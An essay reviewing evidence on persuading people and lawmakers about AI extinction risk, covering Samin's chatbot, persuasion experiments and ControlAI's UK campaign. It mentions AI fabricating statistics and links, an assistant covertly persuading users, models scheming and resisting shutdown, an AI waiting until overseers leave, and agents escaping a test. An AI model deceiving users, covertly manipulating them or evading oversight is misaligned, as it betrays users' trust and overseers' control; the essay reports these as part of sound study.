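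Both guides tell speakers to offer hope, and the Center for AI Safety warns against hyperbole. Samin tells speakers not to hedge, even if they think everyone is likely to die. A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can follow all this advice, but one who puts it at 90% may have to choose which parts to follow. The Center for AI Safety also encourages people to describe how they came to care about AI safety, whereas Samin thinks the listener's reasons matter more than the speaker's. None of the three guides includes a test of its advice.

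### "We can just switch it off"

Suppose Dennis, who repairs lifts, tells a friend that if an AI misbehaves, we can just switch it off. The friend asks who would switch it off, and when, rather than explaining data centres and backup copies. "The company," says Dennis, "as soon as it does something it shouldn't. Every lift I look after has a stop button." Dennis already accepts that an AI might misbehave, so the friend turns to what he seems to have missed, which is that an AI might take the button into account. "Your lift doesn't know about the button," the friend says. "Suppose it did, and it was cleverer than you, and it was trying to reach a floor you'd never let it go to. When would it make its move?" Dennis thinks about it and says, "After I'd gone home." The friend says that this is what worries them, and that they don't know how close today's systems are to being able to do it.

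Two people who say that an AI could simply be switched off may need different answers. A nurse might think that a program has no reason to avoid being switched off, and would need to hear why almost any aim gives it one. A hospital manager might already understand that, but not have considered that the wards could no longer run without the system.

Dennis might also reply that engineers could pretend to go home, then watch what the lift does. That is a good idea. An honest friend would tell him that researchers do try to catch AI systems this way, but that nobody knows whether it would work on a system much cleverer than its testers.

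### A chatbot that takes objections

In 2025 Samin's group built a chatbot to hold such conversations. It answers visitors' questions and responds to their reasons for thinking that AI won't kill everyone. It also asks for their age and profession, and uses the answers to choose explanations they will find intuitive. The group wants to learn which questions people from different backgrounds have and how they respond to different explanations.

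Samin announced the first results in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025). After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10. Samin judged about a third of the chatbot's responses to be "basically perfect".

The scale mixes two questions. Someone who learned something useful and still disagrees could reasonably choose 7, while someone who agreed all along might choose 0 because nothing changed, as at least one person did. Without that answer, the average would be about 4.65. Nobody asked visitors what they thought before they started, so the ratings can't show how much anyone's views changed.

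Samin acknowledges that the people who leave a rating may also be unusual. Suppose 500 people use the chatbot and it persuades 20 of them. If 60% of those 20 leave a rating, but only 2.5% of the other 480 do, each group will leave 12 ratings. Half of the 24 raters would then be people the chatbot had persuaded, although it had persuaded only 4% of its users.

Later figures suggest that the average depends heavily on who visits. On 10 October 2025 Samin reported that the average was noticeably higher among people who came through the group's advertisements, though the median was the same. The average for all visitors had fallen since he posted about the chatbot on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom already agreed with the chatbot. A reader who had measured "conversions" from articles and videos suggested doing the same for the chatbot with about 300 paid participants, and Samin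 liked the idea. No such test seems to have appeared. A better test would randomly give half the participants a chatbot that talks about something else.

### What users disliked

The critic titotal asked the chatbot about expert opinion. It gave a figure of 69% and a quotation, neither of which was in the paper it cited, and its links led nowhere. The critic called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the page warns about invented links and that most conversations are about arguments, not surveys. He added that in another exchange with titotal, the chatbot had said without being asked that most surveys of machine learning researchers give much lower estimates. His reply is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate lying. But a person following Samin's guide would have to retract the 69% figure, and a visitor who didn't check the link would not learn that it was wrong.

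Several people complained that the answers were too long. One asked a single question and got answers to three, which Samin blamed partly on the design of the page. He said the group had not found a way to make the answers short and still valid.

Another visitor felt from the start that the site was meant to convince them of something, and became guarded. They suggested asking people about their beliefs and listening before questioning them. Samin thought it would be misleading to claim that the site cared about visitors' opinions, and preferred to suggest to visitors that they were missing information important to their own goals. A developer of a similar chatbot said his team had also failed to make theirs curious. He said such systems tend to start agreeing with whatever the user thinks when pushed in that direction.

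One user complained that after they told the chatbot humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and should stop, it kept trying to convince them that the sixth was loaded too. The user already agreed about what to do, so a speaker using Samin's method could have stopped arguing at that point.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Researchers have tested conversation much more carefully on other subjects. The best-known method is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a voter's own experiences instead of reciting arguments. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where campaigners wanted to reduce prejudice against transgender people. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to recall a time they were judged for being different,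 and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same.

Broockman and Kalla first recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated survey, then randomly assigned half to this conversation and half to one about recycling. Only 501 came to the door. People who open the door to canvassers may hold different views from those who don't, so the recycling conversation gave the researchers a comparison group that had also opened the door.

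The conversations made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale from 0 to 100, and the difference was still there three months later. Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups in the first two follow-up surveys. The researchers suspected that many voters in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition. Support was then 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale among voters who had had the conversation, and the gap remained after voters saw an advertisement attacking the law. Because this gap appeared only after the researchers added the definition, the evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on prejudice.

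Deep canvassing has worked in other places, though not always as well. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that it also works by telephone, with somewhat smaller effects. In *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes*, conversations about sending fewer people to jail changed views for at least a week, but the effects were limited after six months or once people had heard the other side.

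Attentive listening may not make a conversation more persuasive. In *Listen for a change*, trained canvassers held video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and whether they listened attentively and without judgment. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser, but the story was just as persuasive without it. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, found something similar with chatbots that argued against people's political views. Views became less extreme overall, and chatbots that listened actively did more to improve people's feelings towards human opponents.

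These results don't refute Samin, because he listens mainly to find out what to say, while the canvassers already had their story and didn't need to adapt it to what they heard. But the results suggest that sympathetic listening won't make up for the wrong explanation. They also give some support to the Center for AI Safety's advice about personal stories. Kalla told The Assembly that in later research, the canvasser's own story had turned out to be the most important one.

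### Arguing with a machine

In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had an AI argue against the theory. Belief fell by 20% on average, according to MIT Sloan. *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that people who talked to the AI about something neutral, such as cats and dogs, lowered their belief ratings by only 1%.

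In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why this works by changing one part of the conversation at a time. Belief started at about 80 out of 100.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| They told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
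| They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly made a difference. In a second experiment, the full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an unrelated conversation. A single message responding to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

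This is encouraging for Samin's group, since it suggests that the chatbot could give shorter answers and be open about wanting to convince people. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the full effect, so it could have missed a smaller loss. Participants also had a reason to stay until the end because they were paid, while a website visitor faced with long answers can simply leave.

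The AI also had an easier subject than AI risk. It could tell someone who doubted the moon landings that the flag stayed extended because it had a rod along its top edge. No fact of that kind settles whether people will be able to control an AI that doesn't exist yet.

Political opinions may be a closer comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. With one model they were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and with another 52% more, or roughly 10 points compared with 7.

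Smaller studies have found less benefit from conversation. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), chatbots did about as well as a fixed text or a paid human persuader. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither tailored messages nor long conversations beat a single basic argument. Walter's two experiments had just over 800 people each and could easily have missed a three-point gap, so the larger study deserves more weight on this question.

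Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight ways of arguing. The most persuasive was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the AI only to be as persuasive as it could. The AI was less persuasive when told to imitate deep canvassing than when given that simple instruction.

Giving the AI information about the listener added less than half a point on average, even though in some versions this included people's own explanations of their views. Knowing a visitor's age and profession therefore probably doesn't improve the chatbot's answers much. The comparison is slightly biased against Samin's method, because an AI without this information can still learn about someone from what they say during the conversation. The group also asks for these details to learn which people raise which questions, and the result doesn't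 affect that reason.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The AI's claims were also less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by about 16 points, with about 30% of the AI's claims inaccurate. titotal's 69% could be an example of the same problem, in which a model pushed to supply evidence invents some.

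The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An advocate could therefore probably check a chatbot's claims and remove the false ones without making it much less persuasive. This supports Samin's view that advocates lose little by being honest, but it doesn't show that true arguments have an advantage over false ones, because most listeners can't tell which claims are true.

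### How much lasts

Estimates of how long the effects last vary widely. Bailey and Torres (2025) summarise one experiment in the table, which was published in *Nature*. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports the follow-up. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, also in the table, an AI held deep-canvassing conversations about immigration with American adults.

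| Conversation | Subject | Time until follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla, in person | Transgender people | Three months | No clear fading |
| Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiment, by AI | Conspiracy theories | Two months | No clear fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, by AI | British political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Immigration | Five weeks | 30% to 40% |
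| The *Nature* experiment, by AI | Presidential candidates | Several weeks | About a third |

Even less of the change in opinion remained in the 2026 experiment that compared AI with expert human persuaders. Catastrophic AI risk is probably like the political subjects, since people will keep hearing from both sides afterwards. If so, an advocate who moves a listener by 10 points can expect about 4 of them to remain after a month.

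### Has anyone tested this on AI risk?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to talk about extinction or loss of control and others to talk about something else. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard, but its members mostly watched two other people talk.

Some experiments come close. *DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss either policy proposals or travel with an AI. Six of its twelve policy topics concerned how people and chatbots interact. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) includes scenarios in which people choose between proposals with different effects on the safety and control of AI models. As its title indicates, models can persuade people without first planning around what those people know and want, though Samin considers such planning essential. But choosing between ready-made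 proposals is much easier than accepting a four-step argument about the end of human control.

Campaigners have also discussed AI risk with voters on their doorsteps. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, which draws on canvassing for politicians who favour AI safety, reports that voters became much more willing to discuss existential risk over about six months. Other volunteers had similar conversations, so one canvasser's charm doesn't fully explain the finding. But a voter can enjoy the conversation without changing their mind, and nobody compared these voters with others who had talked about something else.

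A proper test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss AI risk with a trained advocate, AI risk with a chatbot, or recycling with a chatbot, and ask for their views on AI risk before the conversation, right after it and a month later. A fourth group could read a short article about AI risk, to show whether the conversations were worth the extra effort.

### Depth at scale

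If a chatbot can hold a good conversation with millions at once, campaigners may no longer have to choose between persuading a few people thoroughly and reaching many people briefly. A chatbot removes the shortage of advocates. Broockman and Kalla needed 56 canvassers to reach 501 people, and half of those people talked only about recycling.

Using a chatbot doesn't remove the shortage of attention. A thousand nine-minute conversations take 150 hours of listeners' time, whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a short message. So if fewer than about two thirds of the people who would read the message are willing to have the conversation, the message will change opinion more in total. This will usually be the case, because most people who see an advertisement for a chatbot about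 human extinction will not click on it. Conversation would still be the better choice if the campaign needs supporters who understand the argument well enough to explain it to others, but none of these experiments measured that kind of understanding.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show how large the attention problem is. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For some, the assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. A single open conversation on the subject moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

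Four in ten of the people whose assistant was secretly trying to persuade them never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page. Those who did usually got a passing mention. They were also slightly more likely than others to think the assistant was biased, and less willing to keep using it. Samin's rules would forbid this secrecy anyway. An honest chatbot needs users who are willing to talk about AI risk, and they are likely to be people who were already interested.

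### The same tool for any cause

One reader asked Samin whether his chatbot depended on being right, or whether somebody could build one to persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that it did depend on being right, because it relied on valid arguments. But he worried that somebody could alter its instructions to argue for anything, so he shares them only with a few organisations he trusts.

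The evidence suggests that chatbots could persuade people to dismiss AI risk. In the open conversations that Velez and colleagues tested, the same AI argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters. It moved both groups, the supporters more. Both sides of that question have reasonable arguments, so this doesn't show that an AI could argue as effectively for a plain falsehood. But informed people also disagree about AI risk, and an AI company could pay for a chatbot that argues there is nothing to fear.

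Warnings offer listeners some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that people saw before talking to an AI that was trying to change their views. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people who had been led to see the AI as biased rated it as less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, so calling an AI biased may weaken it more than disclosing its aim. But such warnings would also work against an honest chatbot, and Samin's critics have already made that accusation of bias.

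Keeping the instructions private gives little protection, because anyone can write effective ones. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people by more than eight points when its only instruction on how to argue was to be as persuasive as it could.

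## Briefing British lawmakers one at a time

A campaign for a new law can start with a small audience. Fewer than 2,000 people sit in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so a small team could try to invite them all to a briefing. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began inviting them in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament.

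The campaign's leader, Leticia García Martínez, wrote its main record, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. Over 100 parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement.

### What happens in a briefing

In her earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to read up on AI. That may be why cold emails worked better than she expected. She followed up persistently, and at the end of each meeting she tried to ask which other colleagues might be interested.

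A briefing lasts 45 minutes, and usually two people from ControlAI attend. They begin with the signatories of the CAIS statement, because if García Martínez opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she doesn't think she has the authority to answer convincingly on her own. She hands over the statement with its list of names, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the AI companies. As lawmakers read down the page, some remark on finding Bill Gates there. She then says that she also wondered what was worrying these people, and starts to explain.

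The appeal to expert opinion did badly in the AI Impacts polls, but the text used there cited a low probability, whereas ControlAI shows lawmakers famous names. ControlAI also uses the experts only to get lawmakers to listen to the argument that follows.

García Martínez keeps that argument simple enough for a lawmaker to repeat. She says AI is "grown, not built", and many lawmakers were surprised to learn that an AI can deceive its users or resist shutdown without any engineer having programmed it to. She supports this with a 2024 experiment by the safety group Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against their developers, and a newspaper report on the subject. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe before the public uses them.

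A lawmaker who signs will have to explain the decision to colleagues, journalists and voters, and will need a better reason than having liked the presenters and their presentation. In terms of the transmission argument, García Martínez is preparing each listener to pass the case on.

Some of the objections are familiar. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Others suspect that the heads of AI companies warn about AI as a form of advertising. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees gave up millions of dollars to do the same. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, which answers the objection but doesn't show that the danger exists.

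Another parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do, since they could "go home very aware" and still not know. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier.

She keeps about 80% of the presentation the same and experiments with the rest. She tries new arguments on staffers first, because they ask more questions and admit when they don't understand. Parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she judges success by what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague, hosting an event or signing the statement.

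### The word nobody would sign

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the second, the signatories agree that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they call on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

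When ControlAI first showed this text to some MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez almost believed them. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed it.

The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign, but they may have been right that the word "extinction" puts people off. About half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs don't sign, and García Martínez doesn't mention offering anyone a version without the word. Lawmakers can also sign without believing there is a risk of extinction, since the word appears only in a description of what experts have said.

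With so few lawmakers, an experiment could not have measured how many signatures ControlAI lost by using the word. Suppose a milder text would have raised the share who signed from a third to a half. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, ControlAI would have needed to show each version to about 130 lawmakers, in total nearly twice as many as García Martínez had briefed by February 2026.

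Her lesson is to ask how many people a piece of advice comes from, and to demand much more evidence before changing a core message than a minor one. But besides being few, the advisers were guessing how other people would behave. They may also have all been repeating the same Westminster wisdom, in which case their agreement was not much better evidence than one person's opinion. It would have been more useful to brief each of them fully and then ask them to sign.

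Her rule also has a drawback, because a campaigner who protects favourite messages from criticism can keep using a bad one for a long time. ControlAI risked only a few meetings by ignoring the advice, and would soon learn from the signatures who was right. An advertiser who ignores similar advice may lose the whole budget. The public may also react to the word differently from the way lawmakers do after 45 minutes of explanation.

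### Did support reach a critical mass?

García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because she was still refining the explanation and lawmakers saw a risk in going first. Support then grew steadily to about 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, she says, each signature took less effort, because supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and lawmakers found it easier to join when they saw people they trusted on the list. This is roughly what a threshold model would predict.

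Dated supporter counts allow a partial check. At one signature for every three lawmakers briefed, the 70-odd lawmakers briefed by mid-May 2025 would have produced about 25 supporters. The total passed 100 in the week of 11 December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. In their assessment of the campaign, lgonza and a co-author give a total of 125 for 5 May 2026. Ahmed (2026) still put it at "more than 125" on 30 July in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

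| Period | New supporters | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 25 | 4 to 5 |
| Mid-May to 11 December 2025 | About 75 | 11 |
| 11 December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | About 25 | 5 |
| 5 May to 30 July 2026 | Apparently few | Close to 0 |

Growth in support sped up during 2025. If it had been constant up to the 100 supporters reached in December, ControlAI would have had about 45 in mid-May, more than it actually had. But the counts don't show that growth sped up at 40 or 50 supporters, because a steady 11 a month from mid-May onwards would fit them equally well.

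In early 2026, new signatures were arriving at less than half the earlier rate, although a campaign reaching critical mass would be expected to gain them faster. García Martínez wrote at the time that the message was spreading "faster and faster", and she could point to lawmakers raising it in debates and articles. Signatures may have slowed because the most willing lawmakers had already signed. ControlAI had also started to press for a ban on superintelligence, so it may have stopped putting much effort into the old statement.

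Hiring probably doesn't explain the faster growth in 2025. García Martínez had held at least 78 briefings by mid-May, including those for lawmakers' staff alone, which leaves about 60 for the next nine months. Her pace fell from around 12 a month to about 7, while signatures more than doubled. Also, only about three people worked on British lawmakers.

Later briefings produced more signatures per meeting than earlier ones. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who were briefed and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings held by May 2026 would have produced about 78 signatures. If about 23 of those came from the first 70 meetings, the other 90 produced about 55, a success rate of around 60% compared with 33% earlier. Some people from early meetings may have signed later, which would make the true increase smaller. Social proof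 or a better presentation could explain the rise.

By the same calculation, about 47 of the 125 supporters must have signed without a briefing, or before it began. This is the best evidence that support spread between colleagues, but it isn't conclusive, because some of these supporters may simply have agreed with the statement when they read it.

Emails from constituents played some part. ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails. lgonza estimates that these emails led directly to only five to ten signatures. But an MP who has received twenty emails on a subject may be more willing to accept a meeting about it, and most of the emailing began in the second half of 2025, when support was growing fastest.

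News about AI is harder to rule out as a cause. García Martínez herself names both harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside influences. In February 2026 a group of MPs wrote to the government about AI tools that can produce sexualised images (TheyWorkForYou, 2026). One of them, Anneliese Dodds, is also on ControlAI's list. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Neither episode came with a burst of new signatures, but both came after the period of fastest growth, so they are weak evidence about what caused that growth.

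ControlAI could learn more by recording how each supporter arrived, whether through a cold email, a colleague's introduction, a constituent or the news. If introductions became much more common once the list reached 40 or 50 names, that would support García Martínez's explanation.

### From a list of names to a bill

Some supporters later argued the case themselves. One of them, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), called for a law on the most powerful systems, with the government's AI Security Institute as the regulator. The House of Lords discussed the subject twice in January 2026. In the first debate, a peer warned that intelligent machines would not let people unplug them, and recommended the film *Ex Machina* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt opened the second debate, on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's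 *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition and urged the government to take the lead.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency that threatened catastrophe. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the amendment as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the full text, in which the word "superintelligence" appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months.

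Sobel's amendment came before the Commons on 16 June, grouped with many others. MPs voted on three amendments that day, not including Sobel's, and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill passed.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gave 13 November as the date of its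 next stage, the second reading. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little time and usually lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

So far the campaign has produced debates and proposals but no law. The government has given AI more attention, and its AI minister now attends cabinet, but lawmakers had reasons besides the campaign to press for this. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's letter to the minister on 4 September, began with the OpenAI agents that had escaped in July.

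### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They found it among the fastest and most efficient, and concluded that giving it more money would be one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest and published their figures for others to criticise.

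The headline comparison is of lawmakers recruited per year. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. Just under half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, so a fairer comparison, counting only MPs, gives quite a different result.

| Campaign | What it wanted | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
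| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 45 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | About 118 | About 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The claim about efficiency is also shaky. ControlAI gained about 31 lawmakers a year for each person working on Parliament, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45 if it had one or two such staff, as lgonza says.

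The result is still impressive for a campaign on such an unfamiliar subject. The People's Pledge got Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. But the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, while ControlAI has not yet achieved anything comparable.

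The assessment also addresses whether these lawmakers would have spoken out anyway. It attributes their statements mainly to ControlAI, because lawmakers in no other country had acknowledged the extinction risk so strongly. That is reasonable evidence, but Britain also differs from other countries in having hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to study the risks.

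The people ControlAI has persuaded also don't control what the government proposes. In the published records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found that ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI.

### What a signature is worth

A lawmaker may risk very little by signing. The government had already promised to regulate the most powerful AI, so a Labour MP who signed was asking it to keep its word. About a quarter of the signatories sit in devolved legislatures and have no vote at Westminster. By May 2026, lgonza had counted 20 public statements about extinction from superintelligence that arose from the briefings, but only a dozen MPs had signed the March amendment.

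The September letter is the best reply to this objection. More than 70 members of the two Houses signed it, even though it asked for a ban that the government had just rejected. If nearly all of them were among the 93 who had signed the original statement, about three quarters of those supporters had moved to a more demanding position. Starting with a mild request may have helped, because a lawmaker who has signed one has a reason to listen to the next proposal.

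Supporters can still want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. The two aims are compatible if the money goes to specialised systems, which the statement praises. But wanting both also resembles the reaction of Karnofsky's friend, who heard that AI was powerful and dangerous and wanted to help the right country build it.

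Another objection is that the signatories selected themselves. ControlAI says that half of the lawmakers it briefs sign, but most of Parliament has never had a briefing, and lawmakers who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore it. ControlAI can answer that it needs allies and has no reason to start with the people who are hardest to convince. That is a good answer if the aim is to start a debate or a bill, but passing a law will eventually take hundreds of MPs, and the response so far is a poor basis for predicting how the rest of Parliament would respond.

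Finally, ControlAI is largely evaluating its own work. García Martínez works there, and the outside assessors have close ties to it and took much of their data from its staff. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting these people, since anyone can look up the debates and proposed laws, and a lawmaker wrongly listed as a supporter could complain. But outsiders can't check how many invitations ControlAI sent, how many lawmakers said no, or how many would have signed without a meeting.

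### Washington and Ottawa

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, had tried something similar in the United States. In May and June 2023 he held about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with congressional staff. He found them curious and without fixed opinions. He usually listed loss of control among other dangers, without stressing it. Many offices asked whether he had draft legislation, and he wished he had brought a one-page summary from the start.

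Wasil thought he had mostly made staffers think about AI more and give it higher priority in their offices. He was not collecting signatures, so there is little other evidence of his effect. A reader with experience of Washington doubted this, because staffers may have a hundred priorities and many are good at pretending to listen. ControlAI avoids some of this uncertainty by asking for a public commitment, and it usually meets British lawmakers in person. We can't tell from Wasil's meetings whether ControlAI's blunter message works better. He later came to think that advocates should explain more about sudden jumps in AI's abilities, and that there was more interest in this than in 2023.

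ControlAI began its own work in Washington in mid-2025. Within about nine months, with little more than one member of staff, it had met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. Like Wasil, it has mostly spoken to staffers. ControlAI also reports helping Americans send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and refuses to support a halt to data centres, because that would not deal with the extinction risk. This keeps its message consistent, but it may lose some allies who care more about data centres than about extinction.

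In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings at which he and several other critics of superintelligence testified. He calls Britain a "proof of concept" and plans to expand in the United States and open in every other G7 country. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide.

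The early results abroad show that ControlAI's staff can get meetings there too. They are weaker evidence that the meetings persuade people, because Miotti gives the number of briefings but not the number of American or Canadian supporters. The new campaigns also aren't independent of the first. ControlAI can now tell a Canadian senator that dozens of British lawmakers have signed, which should make its work easier.

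A new country would also be a good place for an experiment. ControlAI could invite a random half of the parliament to briefings in the first year, then search the official record for speeches about superintelligence. If 10% of the invited members raised the subject and 2% of the others did, about 135 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the comparison would include invited members who never replied, self-selection could not distort it. However, members who came to a briefing might persuade uninvited colleagues, as ControlAI hopes they will, and this would make the measured effect smaller.

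## Testing which messages work before a public campaign

ControlAI can try a sentence on one lawmaker and change it before the next meeting. A national television campaign has to finalize its wording before it airs, so campaigners usually pay to test messages on a small sample of the public first. In an October 2025 test, Americans compared short messages about AI, and the ones about extinction ranked last. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, one story made catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

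### Eighteen messages in order

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the October test with 1,063 Americans from online survey panels. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four of the 18 messages at random, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

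Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

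The weapons result matters because a pandemic that somebody engineered with AI would also be a catastrophe. People may therefore accept a warning of mass death when it involves a familiar kind of weapon, which doesn't fit well with the theory that they shut out any reminder of dying. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the score.

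Even the winning theme may not produce much action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What a ranking can't show

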